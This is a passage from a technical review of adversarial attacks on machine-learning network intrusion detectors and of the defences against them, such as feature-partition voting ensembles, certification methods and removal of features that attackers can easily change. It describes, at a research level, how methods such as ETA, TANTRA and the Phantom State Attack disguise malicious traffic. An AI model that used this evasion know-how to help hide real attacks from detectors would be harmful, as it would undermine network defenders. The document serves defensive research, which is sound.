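The kind of traffic affected success much more than the attack method did. Pointwise and Boundary both disguised 68.2% of the flows from one denial-of-service tool, HOIC, against all three networks, but both almost never succeeded with flows from another tool, Hulk. Since the two attacks search so differently yet had the same success rates, whether a flow can be disguised probably depends on the flow itself and the rules.

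The overall rate of 31% may also be too high. The sample was drawn at random from the test set, so it included flows that the detectors already missed. About a tenth of the sample was "infiltration" traffic, and versions of the same networks trained to identify the type of attack classified 91% to 97% of that traffic as benign before it was altered. Infiltration flows accounted for nearly a fifth of Pointwise's successes.

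### ETA: choosing features that fool many models

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, assume that the attacker gets no answers from the detector. Their attack, ETA, works in four steps:

1. Train a group of substitute models, including both neural networks and decision trees.
2. Select features that are important and sensitive. A feature is important if it adds a lot to the model's accuracy on average, over many combinations with other features. It is sensitive if changing it alone often fools the model.
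3. Try small random changes to the selected features to estimate which direction lowers the substitutes' scores, and move that way.
4. After each move, apply a "remapping" that keeps forbidden features fixed, holds the others within the range seen for that type of attack, and recalculates any feature that follows from others by a formula.

By default, ETA selects from the 10 most important features. Varying this number from 4 to 12 changed the success rate only slightly, from 89.9% to 92.0%. The total number of altered features may be higher, because the remapping can change others.

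ETA succeeded about 70% of the time on average across the detectors and datasets. This table compares it with JSMA and Carlini–Wagner on recordings of the Mirai botnet. KitNET is the neural part of Kitsune:

| Detector | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 90.0% | 98.7% | 84.6% |
| Random forest | 0% | 12.1% | 62.8% |
| XGBoost | 7.4% | 18.1% | 59.4% |
| KitNET | 1.2% | 2.6% | 69.7% |

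JSMA's low feature count didn't help when the target differed from the neural network used to prepare the attack. But when ETA used a group of substitute models, limiting it to well-chosen features raised its success against other models by about 30 percentage points on average. This supports a version of the usual argument, that concentrating on a few features helps an attacker who can't see the model.

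Some of the selected features are poor choices for a real attacker, though. For botnet traffic, they included the flow's duration and the sum of the gaps between the sender's packets. That sum is the time between the sender's first and last packets, so the two features measure almost the same thing. For denial-of-service traffic, they included the ratio of packets received to packets sent, which depends partly on the server.

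The data may also have made the attack easier. When Zhang, Han and colleagues divided the total of the gaps into 14 equal ranges, every malicious flow fell into one range, while benign flows appeared in all 14. A small change was therefore enough to move a malicious flow into a range where the model had seen only benign ones. The dataset's attacks were staged, so real attackers' timing might vary more.

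ETA's last test took place on a laboratory network of 12 servers, with an attacker who knew 10% of the data and half of the features. The share of malicious flows that the detector caught fell sharply:

| Traffic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 92% | 12% |
| Password guessing | 95% | 5% |
| Port scan | 97% | 13% |
| Denial of service | 98% | 16% |

Only the original traffic was real in what Zhang, Han and colleagues call an evaluation in a "real environment". They recorded the traffic, extracted its features and then edited the resulting rows. They acknowledge that ETA doesn't modify packets directly and leave the generation of real adversarial traffic to other research. They didn't run the altered port scan, so they couldn't check whether it still found open ports. Zaro's corrected CIC-IDS2017 study provides the same kind of evidence, since it also recalculated linked features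 without producing packets.

### From altered data back to packets

Saving an altered row as packets can undo the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) used FGSM on a detector that, like Kitsune, scores traffic by reconstruction. The attack clearly shifted the scores while the altered data stayed in memory, but saving the data as a packet file and reading it back returned the scores almost to their original malicious level.

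One likely reason is that a packet file can't store some of FGSM's small changes, such as a fraction of a byte. A sparse attack's larger changes might survive better, if any real packets could produce them.

Ennaji and colleagues avoid this conversion by starting with the packets. Their Phantom State Attack shifts the times of recorded packets so that some fall into a neighbouring two-second window, and the extractor then recomputes its five features. Each shift must stay within both a fixed limit and the normal variation in the gaps between that flow's packets. The attack needs no answers from the detector, but it must guess the window length.

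They tried it on 14 categories of malicious traffic from two industrial datasets. With a limit of one second, the share of detected windows that escaped detection varied enormously:

| Dataset and traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
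| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79.4% | 91.4% | 81.1% |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

The highest figures should be treated with some caution because they count a window as a success if the attack empties it. Suppose a slow attack sends one packet in each of two neighbouring windows and the detector flags both. Moving the first packet into the second window empties the first, for a success rate of 50%, but the detector may still flag the second window and raise the alarm. The denial-of-service traffic in DataSense is similarly slow, with few packets per window. Ennaji and colleagues also calculated success for the surviving windows alone, but their main table gives only the figures that include emptied windows.

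This attack would look dense by feature count, since moving a single packet can change two whole rows. But it requires little control, because the attacker changes only when its own packets leave. The number of moved packets doesn't predict success, since the attack also moved packets in the categories where it almost never succeeded. On average, it moved 8.7% of the targeted packets with a limit of 0.1 seconds and 78.4% with a limit of one second.

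Moving more packets made the attack easier to notice. At the smallest limit, 83.6% of the altered backdoor traffic passed a combination of four timing checks, but only 34.0% passed at the largest.

For comparison, Ennaji and colleagues let another attack edit the five features directly and query the random forest. It was much more successful on backdoor traffic than shifting packets was, partly because it didn't have to produce values that were possible in real traffic. It needed 29,120 queries for backdoor traffic and 328,870 for distributed denial of service.

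### Packet-level successes

Ennaji and colleagues also describe several earlier attacks that change packets. TANTRA learns the timing of harmless traffic on the target's network and sends the attack's packets at similar intervals, without changing their contents. It evaded three anomaly detectors an average of 99.99% of the time across eight kinds of attack. TANTRA may change every gap between packets in a flow, and therefore every feature that depends on timing. A rule that favours attacks that change few features would have ranked it near the bottom, although it is one of the most successful attacks on packets.

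An attack by Tan and colleagues changes packets as the attacker sends them. It predicts the features of the flow so far and uses that prediction to choose the next change. The attack evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time.

elShehaby and Matrawy searched the literature from 2022 onwards for attacks that an outsider could plausibly carry out, and single out three:

- Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) add random padding to packets from a computer that the attacker has already taken over. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, but the padding may have no effect or even make the traffic easier to detect.
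- Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) infer how the detector is reacting from indirect signs such as response times. These signs also vary with the load on the network, and watching them for a long time may expose the attacker.
- Debicha and colleagues (2023) prepare botnet traffic against substitute models, changing only the duration, the number of packets and the number of bytes. Their attacker has half of the target's training data, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic.

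An adversarial attack on packets also has to preserve what makes the traffic harmful, which depends on the type of malicious traffic. *PLAA* (2026), which generates features of individual packets instead of flow statistics, lists these requirements for each type. An SQL injection, which sends a malicious command to a database, has to keep its content, while a network scan has to keep both its content and its high rate. By that standard, slowing a scan down to evade a detector would break it, although a slow scan might still be useful to an attacker who can wait.

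### Is evasion still impractical?

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that evading network detectors remains impractical. An outsider can't edit the detector's rows, rarely knows which features it uses, and normally gets no answer from it. Someone who alters packets also has to deal with side-effect changes, as Pierazzi and colleagues described, and keep the attack working. This is a strong case against taking the results of Nassiri and colleagues, TIKI-TAKA or ETA as demonstrations of real attacks. TIKI-TAKA's attacker, for instance, learns the detector's decision from whether the target responds, which works only if the system blocks suspicious traffic immediately.

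The case against TANTRA and the Phantom State Attack is weaker because they don't need the detector's output and change only the timing of packets. But TANTRA requires a recording of harmless traffic from the target's network, and the Phantom State Attack works only on some kinds of traffic.

elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that frequent retraining makes an attacker's knowledge obsolete. They trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and retrained them each day on a mixture of old and new data. FGSM, BIM and PGD then attacked each detector with full knowledge of the current model, or of the model from one or two days before. These are the shares of malicious flows that the detectors still caught under PGD:

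| Detector | No attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining helped a lot, but the ordinary neural network still missed 10% to 14% of the malicious flows under attack, compared with practically none without an attack. The linear model recovered completely, which is surprising because retraining on a mixture that includes the old data would normally leave its weights fairly similar to the old ones.

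All of these attacks used gradients to edit rows directly. elShehaby and Matrawy reason that if the simplest retraining can weaken an attacker with full knowledge, it is likely to work against more limited attackers too. But changing a model most weakens the attacks fitted closely to it. Random padding doesn't depend on the model, and they expect retraining to make little difference to it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how retraining would affect the packet-level attacks that they consider most practical.

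Part of the disagreement is about what counts as practical. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that attacks can harm these detectors but object mainly that the methods are unreliable and assume too much. Also, an attack that needs many flows can still be detected even when each flow is likely to evade the detector. In ETA's laboratory test, the detector still caught 5% of the altered password-guessing flows. If it caught each flow independently at that rate, an attacker would go unnoticed 95% of the time with one flow, about 60% with ten, and only 0.6% with a hundred.

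Ennaji and colleagues succeeded at the packet level by altering recorded traffic, so the other machine couldn't respond to the new timing. They also didn't test whether the altered attacks still worked. Many probably would, because their contents were unchanged, but some attacks, such as Slowloris, also depend on timing.

Feature counts and live results also tend to come from different studies. TIKI-TAKA and ETA restrict which features may change but send no altered packets, while Ennaji and colleagues alter packets but don't report how many features changed in each row. CaFA's phishing test connected altered features to working web pages, but a phisher controls the whole page.

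Industrial process monitoring comes closer to combining the two, because each feature may be the reading of a separate sensor. Ennaji and colleagues cite Zizzo and colleagues, who could hide attacks on a water-treatment system by taking over an average of 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors. They also cite Erba and colleagues, who falsified some of a system's sensor readings in real time on an industrial testbed. A low number of changed features is meaningful if the attacker has to break into each sensor separately.

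## Defences and guarantees against changes to a few features

A defender can guarantee that no change to any k features of a row, however large, will change the model's answer. This guarantee suits tables because it counts features, so it needs no common scale for seconds, bytes and categories. It also covers attacks not yet invented, since it applies to every set of k features and every value they could take.

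Checking the guarantee for a linear model only requires adding up the largest effects that k features could have. If no feature can fall by more than 0.15, the linear detector from earlier withstands any one change, but not two. For other models, the check requires either a special model structure or a much longer search.

### A vote among separate groups

The simplest such structure is a vote. The defender divides the features into groups that don't overlap, trains a small model on each group, and returns the majority answer. Each feature reaches only one model, so altering k features can change at most k votes.

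Suppose 11 sub-models vote 8 to 3 that a flow is malicious. One altered feature can at worst make the vote 7 to 4, a second 6 to 5, and a third 5 to 6. The verdict survives any two changes. In general, the number of changes it survives is

r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂) ÷ 2⌋

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. The lead is halved because every vote that switches takes one from the leader and gives one to the runner-up. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the defender first has to subtract one from the lead.)

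A guarantee that a prediction will not change can hold even when the prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions are guaranteed not to change when an attacker alters up to k features.

### Forests that divide up the features

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to decision trees in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*. To defend against an attacker who can change b features, they randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 groups and train one tree on each. Even if every change falls in a different group, b + 1 trees, a majority, still receive unchanged inputs.

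Calzavara and colleagues call a forest robust when the attack leaves most of its trees untouched, but this doesn't guarantee the right answer. With five trees and two altered features, three trees are untouched, and if one of them was already wrong, the forest can still fail. To make the forest more accurate, they repeat the random division of features for r rounds and combine all the trees, but one feature can then affect up to r trees instead of one.

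These are some of their results on Spambase, a dataset of 4,600 emails with 57 features:

| Model | No attack | Worst single change | Worst two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| 3 groups, 33 rounds | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| 5 groups, 20 rounds | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| 11 groups, 9 rounds | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Random subsets of features | 90% | 82% | 70% |

With three groups and 33 rounds, two altered features can affect 66 of the 99 trees, so no email is guaranteed to be classified correctly. With 11 groups and nine rounds, they can affect only 18 trees, so any email that gets at least 68 correct votes before the attack will still be classified correctly.

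The trees in the last row of the table each saw a random selection of the features. The selections could overlap, so this forest had no guarantee, but it did almost as well as the best partitioned forest. Much of the improvement over an ordinary forest may therefore come from giving each tree fewer features, with strict separation adding a smaller gain and the guarantee.

Trees can also be tested exactly. A tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so a tester needs to try just one value on each side of every threshold. This is still slow for large forests, so Calzavara and colleagues offer a faster check. For each feature, they count the correct trees that use it to classify the row, and assume that altering the feature would make all of those trees wrong. If altering the k features with the highest counts still wouldn't overturn the majority, the row is safe. On a breast cancer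 dataset, with 11 groups and two altered features, this check certified 89.2% of rows, and the exact accuracy was 90.0%. With three groups it certified none, although the exact accuracy was 67.0%.

The method needs many informative features. In the journal version of the work, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) tested it on 178 wines with 13 features. When an attacker made the three most damaging feature changes, the partitioned forest's accuracy was 61.1% and an ordinary forest's was 0%. But 73% of the wines belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have beaten both, whatever the attacker changed.

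### Feature partition aggregation

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents feature partition aggregation, which divides the features among sub-models once and calculates the guarantee for each row from the sub-models' actual votes. The guarantee also covers changes to the training data, because a corrupted column affects only the sub-model trained on that column. The motivating example is a network of sensors in which an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings during both training and use.

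In one of their tests, the ensemble predicts temperatures from 128 features. It returns the median of its sub-models' predictions, which counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. The guarantee works as before, since an attacker can move the median past that limit only by moving enough of the individual predictions past it.

| Sub-models | Correct, no attack | Certified, any one change | Any two | Any three | Any five |
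|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 62.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.6% | 55.5% | 18.4% |
| 21 | 76.1% | 70.8% | 64.7% | 57.7% | 41.5% |
| 31 | 67.1% | 62.8% | 58.2% | 53.4% | 43.9% |

A single model with access to every feature was right 92.7% of the time, so the defender gives up about ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy to use 11 sub-models. Using more sub-models extends the guarantee to more changes, but leaves each sub-model with fewer features. The certified figures are minimums, and a real attacker might do much less damage, because altering a feature doesn't necessarily change its sub-model's vote.

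The main earlier alternative, randomized ablation, hides a random selection of features, runs one model on the rest, and repeats this up to 100,000 times. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. On the temperature data, half of the predictions from feature partition aggregation were correct and guaranteed against changes to any four features, compared with any one feature for randomized ablation. Part of this gap comes from the models, since Hammoudeh and Lowd used boosted trees for feature partition aggregation and linear models for randomized ablation, which can't use trees. With linear sub-models, the figure for feature partition aggregation was three.

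The guarantee is stated in terms of columns, so it also depends on how categorical features are encoded. If a random division puts a categorical feature's 0/1 columns into different groups, changing that feature's value can change two votes. A defender can avoid this by keeping all of the feature's columns in the same group.

### Checking a single model

Other researchers try to prove, without voting, that an existing model withstands k changes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) builds on large-spread forests, a restricted kind of forest for which this check runs in polynomial time. The same problem is NP-complete for forests in general.

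The newest work is on neural networks and images. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering any five pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so the method tests large families of sets at once. For each family, it replaces the network with linear functions that bound its output, then adds up the largest effects that the permitted pixels could have, much as in the linear example above. If the resulting bound doesn't prove the family safe, the method splits the family, for instance by fixing one more altered pixel, and tries again. An exact solver handles any cases that remain.

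This method proved 87.2% of the candidate cases safe for fully connected networks, in an average of 75 seconds. The best earlier method, from *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025), proved 42.5% safe. For convolutional networks, the new method proved 85.9% safe and the earlier one 61.4%.

Tabular data might be easier to verify than images in one respect, because NSL-KDD's 41 features have only about 750,000 sets of five. But Deng and colleagues tested only images, and a proof covering every combination of feature values would include rows that no traffic could produce. A detector might fail verification because of such a row and still be safe against any real attacker.

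### One packet and several votes

Network traffic undermines the voting guarantee in the opposite way, because one action can make all the feature changes the guarantee allows. In the earlier five-packet example, adding 200 bytes to one packet altered five features. This could turn an 8-to-3 verdict into 3 to 8 if each feature is in a different group, but if all five are in the same group, it can change at most one vote, leaving the verdict at 7 to 4 or better.

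The number that matters is therefore how many groups an action reaches. Random division, which both Calzavara and colleagues and Hammoudeh and Lowd use for tables, tends to scatter linked features and so makes this number large. For traffic, it would be better to group features by the actions that change them. The nine features in the five-packet example could be divided like this:

- the smallest, largest, total, mean and standard deviation of packet size
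- the number of packets
- the duration

An attacker who only pads packets can then change at most one vote, even by padding every packet in the flow. An attacker who only delays packets can also change at most one vote. Inserting a packet can change two votes, because it alters both the packet count and the total size. Changing two votes is enough to overturn even a 3 to 0 verdict.

The list leaves out the two rates, which don't fit into any one group. Bytes per second depends on both size and duration, so if it were in the duration group, padding would affect that group too. The defender could drop the rates or merge the groups they connect, but merging would leave only one group, and a vote needs at least three to guarantee anything.

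Grouping by action can also make the sub-models less accurate. Linked features largely repeat the same information, so one sub-model may get several versions of the same fact while another gets nothing useful. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's image tests, groups of neighbouring pixels did much worse than random groups, while groups spread evenly across the image raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over random ones. On the temperature data, neither random nor evenly spaced groups had a consistent advantage, but those columns have no natural order and the test didn't deliberately group linked features.

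Neither team tested network traffic, so the loss of accuracy there is unknown. It probably depends on the dataset. In CIC-IDS2017, some packet-size statistics are almost enough to classify the traffic by themselves, so a sub-model with only size features would be very accurate. The other sub-models might do little better than guessing, but their votes would count equally.

The guarantee is easier to apply to industrial sensors. In the power-grid data that Anthi and colleagues used, a defender could make each of the four measuring units a group and put the logs and alerts in a fifth. An intruder who took over one unit could then falsify all 29 of its readings and still change only one vote in five.

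### Leaving out the features that attackers can change

A defender can also remove the easily changed features altogether. elShehaby and Matrawy propose a perturb-ability score for deciding which ones to remove. It is the geometric mean of five factors:

PS = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅)^(1/5)

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| s₁: role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and similar fields, otherwise 1 |
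| s₂: number of possible values | from 0.5 for two values to 1 for more than 255 |
| s₃: links to other features | from 1 for no links down towards 0.5 for many |
| s₄: access | 0 if the feature describes the server's packets or other connections and the attacker has no indirect way to change it, 0.5 if the indirect way is difficult, otherwise 1 |
| s₅: dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for features such as means, otherwise 1 |

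If any factor is zero, the score is zero and the feature falls in the "low" class. The "high" class starts at 0.87, roughly the score of a feature with one factor at 0.5 and the rest at 1. In UNSW-NB15, 25 of the 47 scored features are low, 4 are medium and 18 are high.

Removing every medium and high feature barely affected detection. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.956 to 0.954. On an improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it stayed above 0.999. These results are encouraging but may depend on the data being staged. The remaining features include the region of the destination address and the application that uses the destination port. In a staged dataset, these two features may partly reveal which machines the researchers chose to attack.

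elShehaby and Matrawy also tested the random-padding attack by Apruzzese and colleagues on recordings of real malware. Before the defence, it fooled a support vector machine with 22.5% of TCP samples and 39.4% of UDP samples, and a convolutional network with 38.4% of UDP samples. It never fooled the other two detectors. After the defence, it failed against all four. In another test, two attacks that edit rows under traffic constraints had succeeded 19.8% and 59.7% of the time, and both fell to zero when the defender replaced the easily changed features with a neutral value.

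The zeros are less impressive than they look, because an attack that changes only features the detector ignores cannot change the detector's output. A harder test is an attacker who knows about the defence and changes the features the detector still uses.

Some of those features may be easier to change than their scores suggest. A count of recent connections can score zero because it describes other flows, but an attacker can raise it by opening more connections. Port numbers also score zero, although a client can usually choose its source port. Bytes per second is in the medium class, but padding a single packet changes it. The defender can avoid this last problem by removing the medium class too.

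elShehaby and Matrawy discuss the result by Sheatsley and colleagues in which control of five random features was enough for success about half the time. They reply that their defence restricts which features an attacker can change, not how many, and that an attacker would probably be left with fewer than five. That seems plausible for padding and delays, but less so for an attacker who can also vary the number and type of connections.

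Replacing features with neutral values lets the defender avoid retraining the model, but it can make detection much worse. On the malware recordings, the support vector machine's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and it caught only 31% of the malicious traffic. Adjusting its threshold and other settings raised the score to 0.82. With retraining, the same model scored at least 0.98.

A defender could put all the easily changed features in one group with a single vote instead of discarding them. The detector would still use these features, but an attacker who controlled them all could change only that vote.

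### Does training against one kind of attack help against the other?

Adversarial training adds altered rows with their correct labels to the training data. A defender usually has to choose which attacks to train against, so it matters whether training against dense attacks also protects against sparse ones.

The linear detector gives a reason for doubt. Compare three sets of weights, assuming that each detector works equally well on ordinary traffic and that the attacker always has to lower the score by 0.8:

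| Weights | Reduction if all four features fall by 0.1 | Largest reduction if one feature falls by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The dense attack depends on the sum of the weights and the sparse attack on the largest weight. Training against the dense attack could therefore produce the third detector, which is the easiest to fool with one change. Training against the sparse attack could produce the second, which resists single changes but is no better than the first against dense attacks. Training might instead shrink weights the model doesn't need, which would help against both attacks.

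A little evidence from tabular data fits the worry that protection against dense attacks doesn't carry over to sparse ones, and may even make sparse attacks easier. In their journal version, Calzavara and colleagues tested Robust Trees, a training method designed for attackers who can change every feature by a small amount. On the breast cancer data, it was right 92.3% of the time without an attack but only 56.2% of the time under the worst single change, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary random forest under the same attack. But the researchers set the method's training budget to 1, as if it were a number of features, when it is meant to limit the size of the changes, and that alone may explain the poor result.

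elShehaby and Matrawy also tried adversarial training, on UNSW-NB15. It reduced the success rates of their two row-editing attacks to 0.8% and 3.9%. They trained the models on the same two attacks, so this doesn't tell us how the models would cope with a different kind.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) studies attacks on images using norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2. It finds that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 give the best compromise between sparse perturbations and smooth ones, in which neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. Smoothness has no meaning for a table, because its columns could be in any order. The paper also leaves out ℓ0 and ℓ∞, and it examines what the perturbations look like, not whether protection transfers between norms.

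Their training method is still relevant because they drew a new p at random for each altered image instead of using one norm throughout. A defender of tabular data could mix sparse and dense attacks during training, then test the model on each kind separately. Unlike a vote among separate groups, this training would give no guarantee against an attack that the defender hadn't tried.
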